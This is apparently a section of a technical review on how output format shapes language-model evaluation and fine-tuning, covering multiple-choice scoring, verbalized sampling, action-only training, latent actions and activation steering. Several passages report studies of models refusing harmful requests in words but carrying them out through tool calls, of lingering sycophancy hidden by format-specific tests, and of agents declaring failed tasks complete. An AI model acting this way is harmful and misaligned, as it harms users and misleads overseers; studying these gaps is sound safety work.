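Nobody can compute the ceiling exactly for realistic agents. Mu and colleagues ran a frozen Qwen3.5-9B in five coding harnesses, where its average success ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%. They estimated the ceiling and mismatch by using a stronger model in place of the ideal policy. Ranking the harnesses by the difference between the two estimates put all five in the right order, which neither estimate did alone. But the estimates came from only three tasks, and the estimates for the top two harnesses differed by just 0.001, so the perfect order was probably partly luck.

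### Option letters and free text

Multiple-choice tests are a common way to measure a model, but its users rarely see that format. A quick way to score them is to compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these probabilities are a very poor guide to what instruction-tuned models write. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token and 50.8% by its written answer, but a Mistral model's two scores were almost equal (53.2% and 53.6%). One likely reason for the mismatch is that chat models often begin with a word such as "The", so all four letters are improbable as first tokens, much like the digits without a leading space in the rating experiment.

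Training on one question format may do little for the others. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Before fine-tuning, GLM4-9B answered 12.1% of the test questions correctly in all four formats. Supervised fine-tuning on all four raised this to 19.6%, while more training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy. Some of the inconsistency must come from guessing, because a model that doesn't know the answers will get about half of the true-or-false questions right.

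Behaviour learned in one output format can transfer unevenly to others, as *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) shows for medical questions. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one of three formats and tested it in all three. A ranked list counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere.

| Training | Option letter (%) | Short answer (%) | Ranked list (%) |
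|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Demonstrations with option letters | 39.6 | 48.0 | 57.7 |
| Demonstrations with short answers | 37.7 | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| Demonstrations with ranked lists | 10.7 | 1.2 | 48.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with option letters | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with short answers | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with ranked lists | 18.2 | 21.9 | 61.6 |

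Reinforcement learning with option letters raised the score by 26 points in that format and by 3 points for short answers, but barely changed the score for lists. Much of the 26-point gain probably came from learning to use the format, since just asking the untrained model to reason before answering raised its option-letter score to 31.2%.

After demonstrations with ranked lists, the model kept writing lists even when prompted for another format, and the scoring program could seldom extract a single answer from them. So its score of 1.2% on short answers doesn't mean it had lost its medical knowledge.

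Training on demonstrations that answered with option letters carried over best to other formats. These demonstrations came from a stronger model and included its reasoning, which may be useful in any format. But the resulting model's lists had 142 entries on average, so its list score overstates how well it did. In Taveekitworachai and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning with short answers made the model worse at both short answers and lists. This gives little support to their conclusion that reinforcement learning is more robust across formats than training on demonstrations.

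Training can carry over better when its format is closer to the one the model is tested on. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) converted hard open-ended problems into easier formats, collected correct reasoning from a model's attempts at them and fine-tuned the model on it. On the original problems, the model then solved 11.1% after training on multiple-choice questions with four options, 15.5% with ten options and 18.9% after training on fill-in-the-blank questions. An easier format can therefore help a model find correct answers it would rarely have sampled, and part of what it learns carries over to the harder format.

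In two studies, models that did better in one format also tended to do better in the other. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), the accuracy of 23 models on clinical questions had a correlation of 0.95 between multiple choice and free text. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. Both studies compared different models, though, and a generally stronger model tends to do better in any format. They don't show that training one model will change its behaviour equally in both formats, which clearly didn't happen with the medical questions.

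### Refusing in words, acting through a tool

A model that declines a request in words may still carry it out when it has access to tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found cases in every model tested where the model refused a harmful request in text but performed the forbidden action through a tool call. In about three-quarters of these cases, the model made one forbidden call and stopped, so they are hard to explain as the model trying out its tools.

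*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat replies with tool calls on 2,304 prompts in five models. In the worst case, a model failed to act safely through tools on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring that signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so a weak refusal signal explains only part of the failure.

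*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) ran a small pilot to test whether more training on written refusals would also correct tool calls. It fine-tuned several models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. For three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful tool calls became rarer and the models kept the harmless behaviour that was tested. Other models did worse. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also called its tool on only 80.7% of harmless requests, two models stopped calling tools on harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated tool-call tokens. Because the pilot used one training run each and no preference pairs, it shows only that training on written refusals can sometimes affect tool calls.

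### One answer or several

Asking for several answers at once is also a change of format, and here incomplete transfer can be useful. Preference fine-tuning often leads to mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this to people's preference for familiar text. If people reward an answer for its quality plus $\alpha$ times its log probability under the reference model, the ideal policy becomes

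$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality alone. Suppose three jokes are equally good and the reference model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the first joke's share rises to 95%.

To look for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula because they are based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. They are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

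The proposed remedy, Verbalized Sampling, leaves the weights unchanged and prompts the model for something like "five jokes about coffee with their probabilities". Even if the model always gives its most likely response, that response is now a set of different jokes.

"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" measures the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%, on a scale where 0% means that all the poems are alike in meaning. When each request asked for one poem, diversity fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, which asks for a list of responses and their probabilities, it was around 30% after both stages. DPO therefore made single answers much more alike without removing the variety that the model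 could produce in a list.

In Verbalized Sampling, the stated probabilities may matter less than the list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. For poems, the probabilities seemed to help more (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found that Verbalized Sampling had no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers in one list. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain list covered 92.8% of the valid answers and Verbalized Sampling 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

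Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap between what a model does and what it can describe. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%, but this is a weak test of knowledge because the prompt had already stated the numbers.

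Their survey experiment is more convincing. For 100 questions from American opinion polls, they compared having GPT-4o answer as 100 different people with asking it once for the overall distribution. The error, measured by total variation distance (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap), was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the single description. Even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, the description was closer to the real poll than the simulated answers were.

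In OLMo 2, the error in sampling from a stated distribution grew with each stage of training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Each stage builds on the last, so these figures don't isolate the effect of DPO. But preference fine-tuning is not the only cause, because the error had already grown during supervised fine-tuning.

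Asking for a list could also bring back answers that preference fine-tuning was meant to suppress. A rude joke that training has made rare as a single answer may still appear in a list of five. This needn't happen, and Zhang and colleagues found no loss of safety with their prompts. But if it did happen, testing only single answers wouldn't reveal it.

### What a test in one format can miss

The format can also raise or lower a safety score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. The models scored 19.6 points better in free text than in multiple choice on a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their free-text scores were also 4.8 points better on a test for social bias, but 9.2 points worse on MMLU. *GYROval* (2026) describes a similar dispute over whether forced choices exaggerate or understate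 the values that models express.

Part of each gap may come from the scoring rather than from differences in the models' behaviour, because a program extracted the chosen letters while another language model judged the free text. According to Gringras, scoring refusals with a keyword-based detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

A harness may also change the format without the evaluator noticing. Gringras tested one that splits each question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the results. It usually dropped the answer options, so most calls received an open-ended question. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points across four benchmarks. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher, so no single correction would convert scores from one set-up to the other.

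For preference fine-tuning, the change in score within each format is more informative than the final scores. Suppose developers train a model to flatter users less, and its score for avoiding flattery rises from 40% to 90% with option letters but only from 60% to 62% in free text. The final gap of 28 points might come from differences in how the two formats are scored. Such differences are much less likely to explain why one format gained 50 points and the other gained 2, provided that each format is scored the same way before and after training. A developer who tested only the option letters would think the flattery was mostly gone, while users reading free text would still see almost as much as before.

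## How can one tell whether the format is the obstacle, and what can be changed?

When preference fine-tuning fails to change a behaviour, the output format is only one possible cause. The training data may contain too few good examples, or the KL penalty may be too strong. Five tests, roughly in order of effort, can help separate these causes.

Suppose developers want a car to pass cyclists slowly on the left. Its model is a vision-language model that writes LEFT or KEEP and then SLOW or FAST, and it can also write ordinary sentences. After tuning on several thousand preference pairs, the car still stays in its lane. (The car's numbers in this section are invented.)

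### Can the format express the behaviour?

The developers can check the format without running the model. They take recordings of people passing cyclists well, convert each one to the nearest output in the format, decode it and run the result in a simulator. If people left 1.5 m of space and drove at 25 km/h, and LEFT, SLOW decodes to 1.4 m and 28 km/h, the format can express the behaviour. If SLOW decoded to 45 km/h, no tuning of the policy would fix this, and the developers would have to add a token, change the decoder or add a residual correction.

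Judging the decoded behaviour is safer than judging the size of the rounding error. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, for a method that re-encodes some of the numbers inside a flying robot's network. Before using the method to change anything, they flew simulated robots with the rebuilt numbers. The robots avoided all collisions in 99.1% of episodes, compared with 99.5% with the untouched network.

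Encoding one example at a time can't reveal the problem with independent heads. For example, a driving model with separate steering and braking heads can encode a swerve or a stop, but it can't safely mix the two. Developers can check for this problem by combining the steering from one good recording with the braking from another and seeing whether the result is still acceptable.

### How rare is the behaviour?

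The developers now sample the reference model in scenes with cyclists, decode every output and count the successes. If there are none in $n$ independent samples, the highest success rate $p$ consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No success in 1,000 tries therefore puts the rate below about 0.3%. Suppose this is what happens with the car.

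That doesn't rule out training finding the behaviour. A training run with 16 samples in each of 1,000 scenes would produce about 48 successes at a rate of 0.3%, but almost certainly none at a rate of one in a million. An average can also hide large differences between scenes, so it helps to sample many times from each of several scenes. If the car had succeeded in 100 of the 1,000 tries, rarity would be a poor explanation, and the developers should look at the comparisons and the KL penalty instead.

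With a token model, one can also measure the probability of the wanted output directly, by feeding the model the scene and that output and reading the probability of each token given the ones before it. Suppose LEFT has a probability of 0.1%, and SLOW has 20% after LEFT. The wanted output then has a probability of 0.02%, so 1,000 samples would include no successes about 82% of the time. Because LEFT is so unlikely, making SLOW certain after it would raise the output's probability only to 0.1%.

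This result also gives the developers a reason to recheck their preference pairs. If the two responses in most pairs share the token LEFT, DPO doesn't directly improve the car's driving where it most needs improvement.

A long output, such as a robot motion of 224 tokens, can have a low probability even when each of its tokens is likely. In free text, a low probability may only mean that the model usually words the same idea differently, so developers should let the model write its own continuation and check whether it means the same thing. Diffusion heads have no token probabilities, but developers can search for a noise input that produces the desired motion.

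### Does another format give a different result?

The car's model can write sentences, so the developers ask it what the car should do, before and after tuning. Suppose its answers recommend passing slowly on the left in 70% of scenes before tuning and 72% afterwards. The model could already identify the better choice, but its driving tokens didn't reflect this, even after tuning. If its written answers had rarely recommended passing slowly, a new format alone would probably not help much. The written answers are only a guide, since the question itself may prompt the model to produce safer answers.

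Training under two formats measures the format's effect most directly, but it also requires the most resources. One copy of the model keeps the two tokens, and another uses a single joint token for each decision. The developers first train the second copy to imitate the original, so both start with the same probabilities. Otherwise the new format could change the ceiling as well as the mismatch. Both copies then train on the same pairs with the same amount of computation, using several random seeds and a learning rate that suits each format.

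Suppose the car passes slowly on the left 3% of the time with two tokens and 4% with joint tokens, while results vary by two percentage points between seeds. Changing the format has made no clear difference, so the more likely cause is that the car's original training data contained few examples of anyone moving left. If the rate with joint tokens had reached 60%, the two-token format would have been an obstacle for this training method, even though it could express the behaviour.

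Das and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on the small network that controls their edits, training it with three output distributions under the same reward and for the same amount of practice. With a Beta distribution, which is naturally limited to a fixed range, 98.5% of episodes had no collisions, compared with 2.6% for a Gaussian and 0% for a Gaussian squeezed into the same range as the Beta. The squeezed Gaussian could express the same range of edits as the Beta, so the difference appeared only in training. Other training settings might have suited the Gaussians better.

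### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the tests find | What to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No output decodes to the behaviour | New symbols, a new decoder or a residual | New symbols start untrained |
| The output exists but is very rare | Demonstrations before preference training | The model may also copy the demonstrators' other habits |
| Probability shrinks gradually over many tokens | A larger unit of action | A larger vocabulary, with parts that are harder to correct separately |
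| A comparison changes choices that people had no view on | A smaller unit, or a different order | Longer outputs, with more chances for error |
| Most samples are invalid | A restricted vocabulary | The rules may also block useful outputs |
| A few tokens decide the result | Training on those tokens only | Faults elsewhere remain |

The car needs demonstrations of moving left. If these raise the probability of LEFT from 0.1% to 10%, the probability of passing slowly on the left rises from 0.02% to 2%. Raising it to 50% then takes a reward gap of 3.9$\beta$ instead of 8.5$\beta$, and the behaviour appears often enough in samples for people to compare it with other behaviours.

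Restricting the vocabulary wouldn't solve this car's problem. Yang and colleagues note in their survey of reinforcement learning for language models that constrained decoding guarantees well-formed outputs, whereas a model using the full vocabulary has to learn from the reward to produce them. But if invalid tokens have 90% of the probability at the first position, blocking them multiplies the probabilities of LEFT and KEEP by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged.

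### Training on actions only

Root-token training updates a single decision near the start of an answer. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, extended the idea in November 2026 to every action that a software agent takes. They started from 1,590 successful sessions by a stronger agent and divided the tokens into context (83%), reasoning (11%) and actions (under 6%). The actions are mainly tool calls, together with the markers that end the reasoning and the turn. The loss is

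$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average over action tokens of } \big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \;+\; \beta \cdot \text{average of } \big(e^{R} - R - 1\big)$$

where $R$ is the average of $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the reasoning tokens in one session. The second term is zero when $R$ is zero and grows like $R^2/2$, so it anchors the reasoning to the original model. It has a gap, because a rise in one token's probability can cancel a fall in another's. A penalty on each token separately would close this gap, but in a smaller model it mostly responded to numerical noise.

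The researchers tuned Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on two tests of coding agents.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original, NVIDIA's figures | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Original, in the researchers' set-up | 63.3 | – |
| Action training, ordinary release | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Action training, allowing for rounding | 69.1 | 72.3 |

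The last two rows used the same data and loss but handled rounding differently during training. A released model stores its weights with limited precision, and the typical change from training was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring values it can store. Rounding therefore left about 97% of the adapted weights unchanged. In the last row, the researchers rounded the weights at every training step and imitated the arithmetic of the software that would run the model, so the training loss reflected the model that users would get.

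The ordinary release scored only 0.2 points above the original in the same set-up, so choosing the right tokens was not enough. Testing whether that choice helped at all would require a comparison with a run that also imitated the reasoning tokens. The 5.8-point gain in the last row is probably slightly overstated, because Sandha and colleagues picked the best of four checkpoints using part of Terminal-Bench itself. For a more compressed version of the model, they picked the checkpoint before seeing any scores, and it beat NVIDIA's figure by only 1.2 points.

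The reasoning stayed much the same. The model used about 2,055 reasoning tokens per step, compared with 2,144 before, and scores on six general tests fell by at most 0.8 points. The number of failed tasks it declared complete fell from 23.7 to 19.8 per run of 89 tasks. However, the compressed version lost 3.1 points on a research test.

With these changes, the average log probability of the teacher's actions rose by only about 0.0005 per token. An average over thousands of easy tokens can hide an important change, so developers looking for the point where probability collapses should examine individual tokens.

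This was imitation learning, not preference training. A preference version could compute the DPO margin from the action tokens alone. That might suit an agent that reasons well but then submits the wrong command. If faulty reasoning led to the wrong command, the same training would teach the agent to act against its own reasoning.

### Choosing among 64 latent actions

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Action*, replaced the unit of action altogether. With their system, CoLA, reinforcement learning chooses among 64 learned codes at each step, where Llama 3.1 would choose among about 128,000 tokens. CoLA has three parts:

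1. An encoder reads the text so far and the next token, and picks one of the 64 codes. The system needs it only during training.
2. A language model, which starts as Llama 3.1 8B, learns to predict the next token from the text and the code.
3. A policy with two billion parameters learns to choose the encoder's code without seeing the next token.

Reinforcement learning then changes only the policy. For each token, the policy samples a code, and the language model outputs its most probable token for that code. Some codes have a recognisable meaning, such as one that covers many programming terms.

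The language model always picks its top token given the code, so with 64 codes, at most 64 different tokens can follow any given text. The codes carry a lot of information, since supplying the right one cut the average prediction loss from 1.77 to 0.45. But a token that people want may not be the top choice for any code, and then tuning the policy could never produce it at that point. Developers could check for this by feeding in the wanted answer and trying all 64 codes at each step to see whether any makes the next wanted token the top choice.

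Jia and colleagues compared CoLA with ordinary Llama on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). They first trained both models on demonstrations. "New" tasks are kinds that weren't in the training data.

| Model | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, demonstrations | 68.6 | 67.9 | 17.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama, then reinforcement learning | 68.6 | 71.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
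| CoLA, demonstrations | 75.7 | 70.9 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| CoLA, then reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 74.6 | 28.4 | 21.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped CoLA more than Llama in three of the four columns, but CoLA had much of its lead beforehand. CoLA also led in mathematics before reinforcement learning, scoring 41.0 on MATH500 after supervised fine-tuning alone, compared with Llama's 36.0. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 42.4 and 38.2. If reinforcement learning started from those fine-tuned models, it added 1.4 points to CoLA and 2.2 to Llama.

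They also tuned both models with reward models trained on preferred and rejected answers for four styles. With the usual KL penalty, GPT-4 preferred CoLA's answers for three of the four styles. Without the penalty, it preferred them for all four, and the ordinary model's answers fell into fixed patterns. For example, when asked for the longest river in Africa, the ordinary model asked what "the longest river" meant, while CoLA answered that it was the Nile. The frozen language model probably protects CoLA from this, because CoLA's policy can choose only among continuations to which that model already gives high probability. The same restriction limits which tokens the policy can reach.

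Setting up CoLA took 200 billion tokens of further pretraining, after which the score on MathQA, a set of maths questions, had dropped from 39.7 to 34.2. Fine-tuning on mathematics also went badly when the encoder supplied the codes. CoLA then scored only 25.0 on MATH500, probably because the codes contained too much information about the next token.

The codes also did not replace demonstrations. In a number game with no demonstrations, CoLA learned the required answer format in about 10 training steps, compared with 20 for Llama, but both then solved only 10–15% of the problems. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have tested latent actions only on models of moderate size. For models that also process images, *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) reports that paired image and text data is too scarce to learn codes with good coverage,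 and adds text-only data to compensate.

### Steering from inside the network

Developers can also change the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, without changing the weights or the format. This avoids a search through possible outputs, but the remaining layers still turn the edited activations into the usual kind of output.

A common steering method takes the average activations in good examples, subtracts the average in bad ones, and adds the difference whenever the model runs. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose a simulated agent reaches a fork with an upper and a lower route. It sees the same thing at the fork whichever route it then takes, so a network without memory has the same activation $h$ there in both the good and the bad example. The examples differ only after the agent has chosen, so the difference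 at the fork is $h - h = 0$.

Their method uses the actions instead:

$$v = \text{average of } (G_t - b)\, \nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes, $a_t$ is its action, $G_t$ is the reward it collects from then on, and $b$ is a baseline. If each route has a 50% probability and $h$ feeds the output layer directly, the gradient is $\tfrac12(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}})$ for going up and the negative of that for going down, where $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ are the output weights for the two actions. With a reward of +1 for going up and −1 for going down, both recordings push $v$ towards going up. The developers then add a multiple of $v$ to the activations at every step.

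This raised the chance of taking the upper route from 43% to 82%. The chance was 86% with fine-tuning and 41–49% with three methods that contrast activations.

In chess, Poupart and colleagues fitted one vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles for each. On average, a vector multiplied the typical probability of the right move by 1.5 on its own tactic. Fine-tuning did about as well but stored 663,552 numbers, compared with 1,152. Using all three vectors together raised the factor to 2.2. Since each tactic gained from the other two vectors, the vectors may partly encode a general push towards tactical moves.

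Steering was less reliable in football. Steering one simulated team towards passing raised its completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, with wide variation between matches. Steering another team towards passing cut its completed passes from 70.2 to 28.2, and a third team took fewer shots after being steered towards shooting. The researchers conclude that results depend heavily on which matches the steering vector is derived from.

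Das and colleagues let the edit change from moment to moment. They worked with eight simulated quadcopters whose network could already reach a goal without crashing, and wanted two groups of four to fly in a square. An autoencoder first splits the activation into features, and the researchers select those that correlate with the wanted behaviour. A small network then learns, through reinforcement learning, how to scale and shift each selected feature:

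$$\ell' = m\,\ell + c$$

The rest of the original network stays frozen. A formation error of 0 means a perfect square.

| Method | Formation error | Episodes without collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.280 | 99.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.199 | 93.5 |
| Residual correction | 0.247 | 94.6 |
| Shifting selected features | 0.096 | 76.4 |
| Scaling and shifting selected features | 0.086 | 98.5 |
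| Scaling and shifting the raw activation | 0.797 | 66.6 |

Fine-tuning started well but got worse later, so stopping earlier might have narrowed the gap. Das and colleagues also tried noise steering, but they had to apply it to a diffusion copy of the policy that crashed more often even before steering, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method works better.

The same approach cut the robots' exposure to surveillance cameras by about two-thirds, even though the original training had no cameras. In crowded scenes, some robots stayed out of view by stopping short of their goals. The network had no features for cameras, so the researchers selected features related to speed and sideways movement instead. The approach also needs access to the network's internals and new training for each behaviour, and it does not guarantee safety.

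Neither study used human preferences, although Poupart and colleagues' formula could accept +1 for a preferred action and −1 for a rejected one. Steering can also test the format. If editing the activations produces the wanted behaviour, the format can express it and the frozen output layers can produce it. A failed edit doesn't show that the format is the obstacle, because the developers may have edited the wrong layer or features.
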